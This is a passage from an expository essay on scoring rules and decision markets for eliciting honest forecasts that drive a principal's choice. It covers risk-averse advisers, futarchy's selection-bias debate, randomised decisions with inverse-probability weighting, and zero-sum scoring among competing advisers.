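The adviser does best by recommending A and reporting 5. Under the quadratic rule, the adviser would instead recommend B, whose result is perfectly predictable. But from the report of 5, the company learns only A's average result. If A had a 10% chance of making $50 million and otherwise made nothing, every number in the table would be the same.

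The company can choose a different price schedule. If it offers ten shares at $2,000 each and ten more at $4,000 each, it learns only whether the adviser expects a profit below $2 million, between $2 million and $4 million, or above $4 million. Any schedule must be the same for every action. If shares cost a third as much when the adviser recommends B, the adviser can buy nine shares worth $27,000 for $13,500. The adviser gains $13,500 and so prefers B.

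Prices must also not fall as the adviser buys more shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Othman and Sandholm left this condition out of their description of the rules that work for two outcomes. For example, the principal could pay $2-r+r^2/2$ after a success and $r^2/2$ after a failure, which meets the conditions that Othman and Sandholm did state. An adviser who believes the success probability is 0.5 then expects 0.875 from saying so and 1 from reporting either 0 or 1, so honesty is the worst possible report. The adviser gets $2-r$ shares, so a more optimistic report buys fewer.

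Traders in an ordinary market can sell short, meaning that they profit if the price falls. An adviser whose recommendation decides the action must not be able to do this, and Oesterheld and Conitzer reach the same conclusion for groups of advisers. The payment $\hat\mu y-\hat\mu^2/2$ allows it if expected utilities can be negative. An adviser who thinks that A will lose $1 million and B $2 million expects a payment of 0.5 for recommending A and 2 for recommending B, the worse action. The principal can prevent this by adding a constant to every rating so that none is negative, which requires a limit on how low utility can go. A function that rises everywhere, such as $G(\mu)=e^{\mu}$, works without such a limit but can expose the adviser to enormous losses.

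Unlike a plain share, paying for the forecast also lets the adviser profit from learning things that make no difference to the decision. Suppose that project A is worth either 4 or 6 with equal probability, and B is worth 3. Finding out A's value can't change the choice, but under $G(\mu)=\mu^2/2$ it raises the adviser's expected payment from 12.5 to 13. Suppose there is also a project C, worth either 5.1 or nothing with equal probability. Finding out C's value helps the company, by 0.05 on average, but raises the adviser's expected payment by only about 0.25. An adviser with time for one investigation will therefore investigate A, which doesn't help the company. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, linear contracts are the only ones that secure the best recommendation without ever creating this incentive.

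The model also covers a principal with private information, such as whether the company's bank will extend its credit. For each possibility, the adviser makes a recommendation and buys shares that pay only if that possibility holds. The principal can also safely ask how likely the bank is to extend the credit and score the answer by the ordinary quadratic rule, because no recommendation affects the bank's decision.

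For all these rules, the principal supplies a price schedule in advance and, for some schedules, a lower limit on the ratings. The schedule need not mention any particular outcome. After the action, the principal rates the outcome that occurred with a number on the same scale as the schedule.

### When the adviser dislikes risk

The adviser who bought five shares in project A has an even chance of gaining $37,500 or losing $12,500. So far the adviser has cared only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies forecasters who value a payment $z$ at $-e^{-\theta z}$, where a larger $\theta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. The forecasts in that paper don't affect the events they predict, but risk aversion can also distort an adviser's recommendation about which action to take.

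Suppose an adviser with $\theta=0.3$, with money measured in thousands of dollars, receives a plain share of $1,000 per million of profit. Recommending A pays $10,000 or nothing, which this adviser values as highly as a guaranteed $2,150. Recommending B pays a guaranteed $3,000, so the adviser recommends B. If the share is a tenth as large, A is worth a guaranteed $463 to the adviser and B pays $300, so the adviser recommends A.

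Small payments therefore make risk aversion less of a problem, and Chen and colleagues defend their assumption of a risk-neutral adviser by saying that the reward may be relatively small. But a small share also gives the adviser little incentive to do research. The contract with the best worst-case guarantee gives the adviser half the profit, which would be a very risky payment for most advisers.

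A principal who knows $\theta$ can correct for it. The payment has to be such that the adviser's valuation of it, rather than the money itself, is linear in the rating. For this adviser, one such payment is

$$z=-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1-ky),$$

where $k$ is small enough that $ky$ stays below 1. With $k=0.05$, the company pays about $2,310 after a profit of $10 million and $542 after one of $3 million. The payment rises faster than the profit, by just enough to offset the adviser's caution, and the adviser recommends A.

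A principal who doesn't know $\theta$ has fewer options. Liu and Saona show that for an event with two outcomes, the only non-trivial rules that are proper for every value of $\theta$ pay a higher amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a lower amount otherwise (apart from some freedom when the forecaster reports certainty). Such a rule cannot elicit an exact probability. They also mention an older solution, randomising over fixed prizes, which works for shares too. The principal makes the chance of winning a fixed prize rise in proportion to the rating, so an adviser who wants the best chance of winning it will recommend the action with the highest expected rating. This requires both an upper and a lower limit on the ratings, since a chance must lie between 0 and 1.

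### Principals who do not maximise expected utility

Some principals rank outcome distributions in a way that no utility function over outcomes can reproduce. Chen and colleagues ask which of these principals can still get a good recommendation from one adviser. The adviser recommends an action and reports a distribution $p$ for its outcome, and the payment depends on $p$ and the outcome $o$. A payment formula is a *recommendation rule* for the principal's preferences if it always leads the adviser to recommend an action whose outcome distribution the principal likes best.

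They prove that, with at least two actions to choose from, a recommendation rule exists exactly when there is a suitable function $G$. It must be convex, have a finite slope everywhere, and give a higher number to one distribution than to another whenever the principal strictly prefers it. The payment is then the familiar

$$S(p,o)=G(p)+G'(p)\cdot(\delta_o-p).$$

An honest adviser expects a payment of $G(p)$, so the adviser wants the action with the highest $G$, and so does the principal. Conversely, under any payment formula, the most the adviser can expect to be paid is a convex function of the distribution. If this function doesn't rank actions as the principal does, there are two actions for which the adviser does at least as well by recommending the worse one.

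A principal who maximises expected utility passes this test with $G(p)=\sum_o p(o)u(o)$. Because this function is linear, the formula reduces to $S(p,o)=u(o)$, the plain share.

If $G$ is strictly convex, the payment is a strictly proper scoring rule, so it also strictly rewards an honest forecast of the whole distribution. For example, consider a principal who values predictability a little for its own sake and ranks distributions by

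$$G(p)=\sum_o p(o)u(o)+0.1\sum_o p(o)^2.$$

The matching payment is the utility obtained plus a tenth of the quadratic score. Adding a forecast score to a share of the utility is therefore exactly right for this principal, but it misleads a principal who cares only about expected utility.

This agrees with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result. For a principal who maximises expected utility over three or more outcomes, $G$ must have the same value for all distributions with the same expected utility, apart from edge cases. That makes $G$ flat in some directions, so it can't be strictly convex. Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly convex $G$ is enough to elicit the whole distribution, but leave open whether it is necessary. It is necessary under their definition, because if every action leads to the same distribution, the recommendation doesn't matter and the payment is just an ordinary scoring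 rule, which must be strictly proper to elicit the forecast.

#### Mean minus variance

Consider an investor who ranks projects by the mean of the profit $x$ minus its variance. This investor does not maximise expected utility, and would even turn down a free coin toss for a prize of 3, because its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 2.25. If $m$ now stands for the mean of $x$, the ranking is

$$G(p)=m-E[x^2]+m^2.$$

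The mean and $E[x^2]$ are both linear in the probabilities, and $m^2$ is the square of a linear function, so $G$ is convex. Its slope in the direction of an outcome with profit $x$ is $x-x^2+2mx$. Putting this into the formula and cancelling terms gives a simple payment:

$$S(p,x)=x-(x-m)^2.$$

The adviser gets the profit, minus the squared distance between the profit and the forecast mean. (The investor can scale this down to a small fraction without changing the incentives.)

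Suppose project A makes a profit of 0 or 1 with equal probability and project B makes 0.4 for certain. An honest adviser is paid −0.25 or 0.75 for recommending A, an average of 0.25, and 0.4 for recommending B. The adviser therefore recommends B, as the investor would wish, whereas an adviser paid only a share of the profit would recommend A. Reporting a mean of 0.7 for A instead of 0.5 lowers the average payment to 0.21.

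With more than two outcomes, this $G$ is not strictly convex, because it is linear across all distributions with the same mean. The payment therefore strictly rewards honesty only about the mean. It does not elicit the variance, even though the adviser recommends B because the investor dislikes variance. The investor gets the right recommendation but does not learn how variable the other projects were.

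Here the investor must supply the formula in advance, including how heavily variance counts against the mean, and afterwards the profit, which an accountant can measure. In general, the principal must supply a convex function over whole distributions. Computing one payment takes only the function's value at the reported forecast and its slope there towards the outcome that occurred. But the adviser must be able to work out what every possible report would earn, so the principal must publish the function or make the payments predictable in some other way. In Chen and colleagues' model, the principal shows the adviser the scoring rule before receiving the advice, so the adviser doesn't need to know the principal's preferences separately.

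#### Preferring a mixture

The convexity condition rules out any principal who strictly prefers a mixture of two distributions to both of them. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. To represent her ranking, $G$ would have to be higher at the coin toss than at either certain outcome. A convex function can't do this, because its value halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. Whatever payment the mother offers, an adviser can do at least as well by naming a child as by recommending the coin toss.

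She could avoid the problem by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that winning the treat in a fair toss counts as a different outcome from being given it. Her preferences may then fit an ordinary utility function, but she has to think of the distinction before she designs the payment.

It is unclear how many people have preferences like hers. Expected utility never allows a strict preference for a mixture, yet people in experiments often choose one. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) found that a preference for mixing is related to how people behave when they make repeated choices. But people may also mix because their choices are noisy or because they are unsure what they prefer. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations and found that fewer than 15% of observations were consistent with a genuine liking for mixtures. (Economists call such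 preferences "convex", although they are exactly the ones that rule out a convex $G$.) On this evidence, the condition excludes some real principals, but probably not many.

It also excludes a principal who first minimises the chance of the bad outcome and considers the other outcomes only to break ties. Suppose X and Y each lead to the bad outcome with probability 0.1, but X otherwise leads to the good outcome and Y to the middling one. This principal prefers X, but switches to Y if X's chance of the bad outcome rises even slightly above 0.1. So $G$ would have to jump from above its value at Y to below it, which a convex function cannot do there. This principal could choose correctly from any list of honest forecasts, but no payment of this kind will reliably get one adviser to recommend the right action.

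## Markets in conditional forecasts, and choosing at random

The payments above all go to one adviser, but a company choosing between solar and wind will more often find that several people each know something about the options. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed pooling their knowledge in a *decision market*. The principal opens one prediction market per action, and advisers trade on what will happen if the principal takes that action. When trading closes, the principal takes the action whose forecast looks best. The market for that action pays out based on the actual result, and the principal cancels the other markets and refunds the traders.

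A contract in the solar market might pay $1 if solar makes a profit. The buyer gets a full refund if the company builds wind, so the contract is worth buying at any price below the probability of a profit given solar. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gets the same effect without refunds by having traders pay for a claim on "war and troops move" with claims that are worth $1 if the troops move and nothing otherwise.

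### Paying for improvements

With few traders, there may be nobody to trade with. Hanson's *market scoring rule* solves this by having the principal subsidise the market. The principal posts a starting forecast $p_0$, and any trader may replace the current forecast $p_{i-1}$ with a new one, $p_i$. Once the outcome $o$ is known, that trader receives

$$S(p_i,o)-S(p_{i-1},o),$$

which is negative if the change made the forecast worse. In an ordinary prediction market, the trader can't affect the score of the previous forecast, so subtracting it leaves the incentive for honesty intact. It also limits the cost. When the principal adds up the payments, every forecast between the first and the last cancels, leaving $S(p_{\text{final}},o)-S(p_0,o)$. Under the quadratic rule with a starting forecast of 0.5, the principal pays at most 0.5 in total, however many people trade.

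The incentive applies to each forecast separately, so a trader who expects to trade again may mislead the others first and profit later by correcting them. Chen and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that traders are *myopic*, meaning that each considers only the payment for the current forecast.

In a decision market, even a myopic trader cares which action the principal takes. For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, a trader who believes $q$ and moves the forecast from $p$ to $r$ expects to gain

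$$2(q-p)^2-2(q-r)^2.$$

An honest trader sets $r=q$ and expects $2(q-p)^2$, which grows with the error in the previous forecast. But the trader collects this only if the principal takes the action that the forecast is about. The trader therefore wants the principal to take whichever action had the largest error in its previous forecast.

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule keeps a single adviser honest but doesn't help in a market. Under that rule, an adviser who honestly reports a probability $q$ of success expects a score of $q^2$, and so wants the action most likely to succeed. In a market, the trader also pays the expected score of the previous forecast $p$, which is $q^2-(q-p)^2$. The trader's expected profit is therefore $(q-p)^2$, which leaves the trader with no stake in success.

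### The last trader

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the company will build whichever plant is more likely to make a profit and one trader is still to come:

| | Market's probability of a profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the trader reports honestly, the company builds wind. The market's forecast for wind was already right, so the trader earns 0. If the trader corrects solar to 1/3 but claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company builds solar and the trader expects to earn $2(1/3)^2=2/9$. The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

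This lie works only for the last trader, because a later trader with the same beliefs could move the forecast for wind back to 2/5 and expect to gain 0.32. The company would then build wind.

Othman and Sandholm found a lie that later traders leave alone. In Chen and Kash's version of the example, the market gives action A a success probability of 0.8 and action B one of 0.3, and a trader believes that the true values are 0.8 and 0.75. The payments follow the asymmetric rule, so an honest correction earns $(q-p)^2$ if the principal takes the action. Correcting B to 0.75 leads the principal to take A and earns the trader nothing. Overpricing B at 0.81 leads the principal to take B, and the trader expects

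$$(0.75-0.3)^2-(0.75-0.81)^2\approx 0.20.$$

The trader could do slightly better by pricing B honestly and lowering A's price to 0.74. But the next trader would then earn a little by restoring A to 0.8, after which the principal would take A and the first trader would get nothing. Nobody has a similar reason to correct B's price of 0.81. A trader who lowers it to 0.75 makes A the chosen action, which cancels the market on B, where the correction would have earned money. Lowering it to just above 0.8 earns a tiny amount but leaves B ahead. Chen and Kash add that the lie is safe for the first trader, who gets zero if the principal takes A.

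Othman and Sandholm proved that every scoring rule allows such manipulation when the principal uses the max rule. To see why some lie is profitable, suppose the market is right about the best action and wrong about another. The last trader earns nothing by being honest, but can correct the wrong forecast and lower the forecast for the best action until the corrected action ranks first. The principal then takes the corrected action and never tests the false forecast, so any rule that strictly rewards accuracy pays the trader for the correction.

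Chen and Kash looked for ways around this problem. A standard scoring rule is enough if traders are sure that the market's final forecast will be right whatever they report, because they then have no reason to lie, but such confidence is hard to justify near the close. The principal could instead pay each trader for the score of their own forecast, without subtracting the score of the previous one. Each trader would then have the same incentives as a single adviser, but the cost grows with the number of traders. Chen and Kash suggest making this offer only occasionally, for instance to one randomly selected trader a day.

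### Dividing by the probability of the action

Chen and colleagues removed the incentive to steer altogether by having the principal choose at random. After trading closes, the principal gives each action $a$ a probability $d_a$ and draws one. The favourite can have nearly all of the probability, but every action must have some, so the decision rule must have full support. If the draw selects $a$ and the outcome is $o$, the score for a forecast $P$ is the ordinary score divided by the probability of the action:

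$$\frac{S(P_a,o)}{d_a}.$$

A trader who believes $Q$ multiplies each possible score by the chance of receiving it, and the probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_a d_a\sum_o Q_a(o)\,\frac{S(P_a,o)}{d_a}=\sum_a\sum_o Q_a(o)\,S(P_a,o).$$

The right-hand side is the score the trader would expect if the principal could take every action and score every forecast. It doesn't contain $d_a$, so the trader gains nothing by changing the principal's choice. An ordinary strictly proper rule scores each row of the forecast. The previous trader's expected score doesn't depend on $d_a$ either, so we can again subtract it safely.

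Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the rest. They will prepare equally for all of them if every question might be graded and the assistant weights the grade by the inverse of the probability of grading that question.

Choosing at random helps little without the division. Suppose the company builds the leading plant with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The last trader corrects the solar forecast to 1/3 and must decide what to report for wind, which they believe has a 0.4 chance of making a profit.

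| Report for wind | Plant that is ahead | Expected gain without division | Expected gain with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Wind | 0.022 | 0.222 |
| 0.3 | Solar | 0.198 | 0.202 |

Without the division, lying about wind multiplies the trader's expected gain by nine, because it makes the principal nine times as likely to test the correction to solar. With the division, the trader expects to gain 0.222 from that correction whether or not they lie, and loses 0.02 by lying about wind.

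Chen and Kash had already found a more surprising failure. They constructed a payment that is strictly proper for a single adviser when the principal chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to their reported chances of success. They then used the same payment in a market. If the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7 and the next trader agrees with them, that trader does best by changing both to 0.75. The trader gains 0.005 whatever happens, and the principal can no longer tell which action is better. A later trader with the same beliefs has no reason to change the forecasts back.

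The division requires full support, and Chen and colleagues prove that every other payment formula requires it too. The proof resembles Othman and Sandholm's for deterministic rules. Suppose the principal gives action $k$ zero probability at some final forecast. While that forecast stands, two traders who agree about every action except $k$ expect the same payment as each other from any report, so honesty can't be the only best report for each of them.

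The case is slightly different when a single adviser's own report sets the probability of choosing each action. Chen and colleagues show that a strictly proper rule may give some action zero probability at certain forecasts, but that arbitrarily close to these there are always forecasts at which every action has a positive probability. They doubt that this exception has any practical use.

#### What the principal has to supply

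The payment depends on the forecast, the outcome and the probability of the action, but not on a utility function, and the scoring rule can be symmetric. Two principals who value the middling outcome at 0.1 and 0.9 can therefore pay their advisers by the same formula and differ only in which action they make most likely.

The principal still has to rank the forecasts, but can wait until they are in. Chen and colleagues point out that the principal doesn't have to fix a decision rule beforehand. The principal can read the final forecasts, give every action a probability above zero, draw an action with those probabilities, and divide the traders' scores by the probability of the action drawn. The traders only have to believe that the principal will do this.

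Choosing at random gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about the whole distribution of outcomes for every action. With three or more outcomes, a payment that reliably gets one adviser to recommend the action with the highest expected utility can't create this incentive even for the recommended action. Random choice also works for principals for whom no recommendation rule works.

Even if every trader forecasts honestly, the final forecast may not combine everything they know. If what traders know about solar is unrelated to wind, the decision market gives them the same incentives as two separate prediction markets. Existing results then imply that the final forecast will reflect all their information, at least after enough rounds of trading. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when information about one action also bears on another.

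### The price of testing bad actions

Suppose the company chooses solar with probability 1/100. Without the division, the quadratic rule would have the trader who moved solar's probability of profit from 2/3 to 1/3 gain 2/3 if solar made a loss and pay 2/3 if it made a profit. Dividing by 1/100 raises both amounts to about 67. The trader's expected gain is still 2/9, but it now comes from a rare, very large payment.

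In their earlier paper *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and the same two colleagues prove that the principal's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of choosing any action approaches zero. They also show how to choose the probabilities on a fixed budget. For each action, the principal takes the largest total payment that could be due before it is divided by the action's probability, and divides that payment by the budget. This gives the lowest probability the principal can afford for that action, and the remaining probability goes to the favourite. In the solar example, the largest payment is 2/3, so a budget of 20 requires a probability of at least 1/30. Building solar with that probability lowers the company's overall chance of a profit by only about 0.002.

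That does little harm because solar is only slightly worse than wind. If an action would bankrupt the company, a 1-in-30 chance of taking it is far too great a risk to accept for good forecasts. The company can leave such an action off the list only if it already knows enough about the action not to need advice.

The assumption that traders are risk-neutral is also less plausible when payments are large. A trader who might owe 67 for an average gain of 2/9 has good reason not to trade, or may be unable to pay.

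Carrying out the draw is also a problem. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager who asks a market which of two developers is more likely to finish on time. To keep the traders honest, the manager must sometimes hire the slower one, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". If the draw selects the slower developer, the manager already has the forecasts and would do better to ignore the draw and hire the other. Traders who foresee this will treat the slower developer's probability of being hired as zero, which gives them an incentive to lie again.

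A principal could sign a contract to let someone else make the random draw and to abide by the result. This seems realistic for a firm that makes hundreds of small decisions and can absorb the occasional bad one. It seems much less realistic for a single large decision, where good advice is worth the most.

### Trading contracts instead of forecasts

Many traders would rather buy and sell contracts than submit probability distributions. In an ordinary prediction market, the two are equivalent. In a decision market with random choice, the payment depends on a probability that nobody knows until trading closes, so Chen and colleagues expected contracts to need variable payouts or large upfront costs. Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) develops a version with traded securities that gives traders the same expected payoff as the scoring-rule version, though the actual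 payoffs may be distributed differently.

A simple contract shows how this can happen. Suppose the company will build solar with probability 0.1. A trader thinks solar would make a profit with probability 0.5, and the market price is 0.4. In one arrangement, if the company builds solar, the trader receives $0.6/0.1=6$ after a profit or pays $0.4/0.1=4$ after a loss. If the company doesn't build solar, no money changes hands. In another, the trader pays 0.4 upfront and receives 10 if the company builds solar and makes a profit. The trader expects to gain 0.1 from either. The second arrangement limits the trader's loss to 0.4, but the trader loses that amount 95% of the time. The market operator must be ready to pay out 10.

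In *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, Wang (2020) describes insurance that would move the market creator's risk to a risk-neutral third party.

The evidence that such markets work is so far mostly theoretical. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, ran simulations in which software agents held different information about a repeated choice. The agents earned rewards under strictly proper decision scoring rules and learned to solve the problem. This suggests that the incentives can guide learning, but simulated agents don't dislike risk or doubt that the principal will follow the draw.

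### Does a conditional price measure the effect of an action?

*Futarchy* is Hanson's name for government by decision markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) objects that a price in the market for an action reflects the probability of an outcome given that the principal takes the action, while the principal wants to know what the action would cause. The two differ whenever something else affects both the choice and the outcome.

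Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin him. Firing Musk would make the rumour more believable, and a chair who wants to ruin Musk might also damage Tesla. The market could therefore predict a lower share price if Musk is fired, even though traders think firing him would in itself raise the price.

Hanson's 2002 slides already list this objection as "decision selection bias". *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay, compares it to confounding in epidemiology. Dynomight made the case at greater length in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*.

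Hanson's essay *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the problem with a board that knows more than the traders. A simplified version has two equally likely cases, with these share prices:

| | If the board fires the CEO | If the board keeps the CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 80 | 60 |
| Case 2 | 100 | 110 |

On average, firing the CEO leads to a price of 90 and keeping the CEO leads to a price of 85. But the board knows which case it is in, so it fires the CEO in case 1 and keeps the CEO in case 2. Traders who understand this will predict 80 if the board fires the CEO and 110 if it doesn't. Anyone who relied on those predictions would keep the CEO, which is the worse choice for someone who doesn't know the case. Hanson designed the original diagram as a worst case and argues that such reversals are rare.

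#### The two coins

Hanson's main reply is that the bias occurs only if new information arrives after traders set the prices and before the principal decides. His remedies are letting insiders trade, announcing when the decision will happen, and letting market prices determine the decision directly.

Dynomight argues that letting market prices determine the decision isn't enough. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. The principal will toss whichever coin has the higher price. A contract on that coin pays $1 for heads, and contracts on the other coin are refunded. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, a contract on B is nearly free of risk. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If B always lands tails, its price will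 fall and the buyer will get a refund. Traders will therefore pay more for B than for A, although A is more likely to land heads given what is currently known.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, in which the organisers revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid B far above A before the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted, but that the prices were right by the close.

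Dynomight then proposed a harder version. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that everyone learns the truth about B. The principal will toss B if the market closes first, or if the truth comes out first and B is heads, which has a total probability of $0.5+0.5\times0.59=0.795$. B lands heads with probability 0.59 overall, so before either event a contract on it is worth $0.59/0.795\approx 0.74$. If the market closes first, the principal therefore tosses the wrong coin. B is only slightly worse than A here, but a B with only a 45% chance of heads would still have a contract worth about 0.62, more than one on A.

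Hanson agrees that these prices are badly biased and answers that principals should avoid such a sequence. A principal who doesn't know when to decide could open a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

Another reply, from So8res in a comment on Dynomight's essay, is that overpaying for a contract makes sense only while other people's information will determine whether the bet goes ahead. Suppose the principal will toss a coin only if its price ends above 50 cents, and a trader who thinks it has a 40% chance of heads accidentally bids it up to 51 cents just before the close. The trader's own bid set that price, so it isn't a sign that somebody else knows better, and the trader should sell. Dynomight accepts that a trader who is certain to be last has an incentive to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

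The last trader has less reason to be honest than this exchange suggests. The argument for honesty applies to someone who is only deciding what to pay for a contract on that coin. The last trader in the solar and wind example can also profit by correcting a price in another market, and wants the principal to make the decision that settles that market. Hanson's remedies reduce the bias by tying the decision closely to the final prices, but this also lets the last trader change the decision.

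Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the principal cancels every bet below some threshold price. Two traders who disagree only about the cases in which the principal cancels the bets will pay the same price under any formula. This is essentially the argument for full support. Another commenter objected that the principal doesn't need every price to be right as long as the best action has the highest one. That is a fair point about the theorem, but the coin examples show that the order can be wrong too.

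#### What random choice changes

A small amount of randomness leaves most of the bias in place. Suppose the board takes its preferred action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Traders will then predict a price of 82 if the CEO goes and 105 if the CEO stays, so the order is still wrong. If the board also divides each trader's gain or loss by the probability of the action it took, the predictions become 90 and 85. Firing is nine times as likely in case 1 as in case 2, but the division makes the bets one-ninth as large in case 1, so both cases count equally. The same division lowers the price of coin B to 0.59, even if traders expect to learn the truth about it later.

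Hanson himself suggests rolling two dice and, if both show one, letting a coin toss decide the policy. Prices for bets that settle only in that event measure the effect of the policy, because nothing can influence the coin. The last trader also has no reason to steer the decision, since the bets pay only when the coin decides. But the bets settle only one time in 36, so they must be 36 times as large to give the same expected reward.

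To limit the losses from random policies, Hanson also proposes that the principal randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the CEO example suggests that they would. If the board cancels 5% of its firings at random, traders will predict a price of about 108 if the CEO stays, still far from the true average of 85. If the bets settle only after a random cancellation, traders will predict 60. That is the right figure to compare with the 80 they predict after a firing, because both describe case 1, the only case in which the board wants to fire the CEO.

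## Scoring two or more advisers against each other

Choosing at random keeps forecasters honest only if the principal will sometimes take an action that looks bad. Hudson found a mechanism that removes this requirement if the principal has at least two advisers who know the same things. The principal always takes the action that looks best, and the advisers compete to forecast its outcome more accurately than each other.

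Every adviser starts by forecasting the outcome of every action. If the advisers disagree about an action, the principal believes whichever forecast the principal likes best. In an example from Hudson's forum post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, three advisers put an action's chance of success at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the principal treats it as 0.6. This is the *optimistic rule*. The principal takes the action that looks best by this rule and everyone sees the outcome. Each adviser then gets a *zero-sum score*, which is the adviser's own accuracy score for that action minus the average accuracy score of the other advisers. With $n$ advisers, action $a$ and outcome $o$, adviser $i$ gets

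$$S(p_{i,a},o)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}S(p_{j,a},o).$$

Here $p_{i,a}$ is adviser $i$'s forecast for action $a$, and $S$ is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule. The scores add up to zero, so the advisers in effect pay each other. The principal can pay each adviser a fixed fee for taking part without changing their incentives.

Kilgour and Gerchak proposed this score in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) for ordinary events, with applications such as betting among several people and surveys on a fixed budget. Hudson later showed what it does when the forecasts decide the action.

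### Competing with an honest rival

Suppose again that A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, and that the principal uses the quadratic rule. If the principal takes an action with success probability $q$, an adviser who reported $r$ against a rival's $r'$ expects to score

$$2(r'-q)^2-2(r-q)^2.$$

The term $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which made a single adviser prefer the more predictable action, cancels because it appears in both advisers' accuracy scores.

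Here are some possible reports from an adviser whose rival is honest:

| Report for A | Report for B | Principal takes | Adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | A | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | −0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0 |

A single adviser could gain by understating A's chance of success. With two advisers, the rival's honest report of 0.5 keeps A ranked first, so the principal still chooses A and scores the false report. The adviser who said 0.2 loses 0.78 to the rival if A succeeds and gains 0.42 from the rival if A fails, for an average loss of 0.18.

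Overstating B does change the decision, but the principal then tests B. The lie in the last row does no harm, because the principal takes A anyway.

If both advisers report 0.2 for A, the principal takes B and both score zero. But either adviser can now gain 0.18 by telling the truth about A, since one honest forecast is enough to get A taken. To keep up the lie, the advisers would have to trust each other not to switch.

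In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit must decide whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. Under the quadratic rule, a single forecaster expects a score of 0.82 if the unit withholds the care and 0.68 if it gives it. The forecaster therefore gains by claiming that the care would make things worse. Now suppose there are two forecasters, and one says that 95% of patients would die with extra care while the other honestly says 20%. The unit believes the honest forecaster and gives the care, and the liar expects to lose 1.125.

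#### Why a rival's score is a good benchmark

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result applies to a single adviser. Correcting that adviser's score for how easy the action is to forecast fails, because the correction depends on the adviser's own forecast. With two advisers, the principal can instead subtract the rival's score, which an adviser can't change for a given action. Once the principal has chosen, each adviser therefore faces an ordinary strictly proper rule, whatever the rival has reported. If the rival is honest, subtracting its score also exactly offsets how easy or hard the action is to forecast, so an adviser can't gain by steering the principal towards an unpredictable action to lower the rival's score, because its own score would fall equally.

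The expected score has the same formula as a trader's gain in a decision market, with the rival's forecast in place of the previous trader's. The last trader in the solar and wind example profited from steering because the market's forecast for solar was wrong. A rival who knows as much as the adviser and also wants to score well has no reason to leave such an error for the adviser to exploit.

### The main theorem

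A set of reports is an *equilibrium* if no adviser can raise their expected score by changing only their own report. Hudson's result is that if there are at least two advisers, and they all know the true distribution of outcomes for every action, then in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and every adviser forecasts that action's outcome honestly. Full honesty about all the actions is one of these equilibria.

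A slightly rearranged version of Hudson's proof uses $d_i(a)$ for the amount by which adviser $i$'s expected accuracy score for action $a$ falls short of an honest adviser's. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, $d_i(a)$ is zero if the forecast is honest and positive otherwise. If the principal takes $a$, adviser $i$'s expected zero-sum score is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d_j(a)-d_i(a).$$

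**Every equilibrium score is zero.** An adviser who is honest about every action has a shortfall of zero whichever action the principal takes, so their expected score is at least zero. In equilibrium, no adviser can expect less than zero, because any of them could be honest, and none can expect more, because the scores add up to zero. All the advisers therefore have the same shortfall on the action taken, since otherwise the least accurate would have a negative score.

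**All advisers are honest about the action taken.** Suppose the principal takes action $c$ and some adviser's forecast for it is false. The shortfalls are equal, so every adviser's forecast for $c$ is false. One adviser gave the forecast for $c$ that the principal likes best. If a different adviser switches to the truth about $c$, the principal still sees that forecast, so $c$ looks at least as good as before and the principal still takes it. The adviser who switched now has no shortfall and the others do, so that adviser's expected score is above zero, and the original reports were not an equilibrium.

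**The principal takes the best action.** Suppose $c$ is not the best action. All the advisers are honest about $c$, yet the principal preferred it to the best action, so every adviser understated the best action. If any one of them reports truthfully on the best action instead, the principal takes it, and that adviser gains from the others' errors. So again, the original reports were not an equilibrium.

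Full honesty is an equilibrium. If all of an adviser's rivals are honest, the adviser's expected score is $-d_i(a)$, which is never above zero and equals zero when the adviser is honest.

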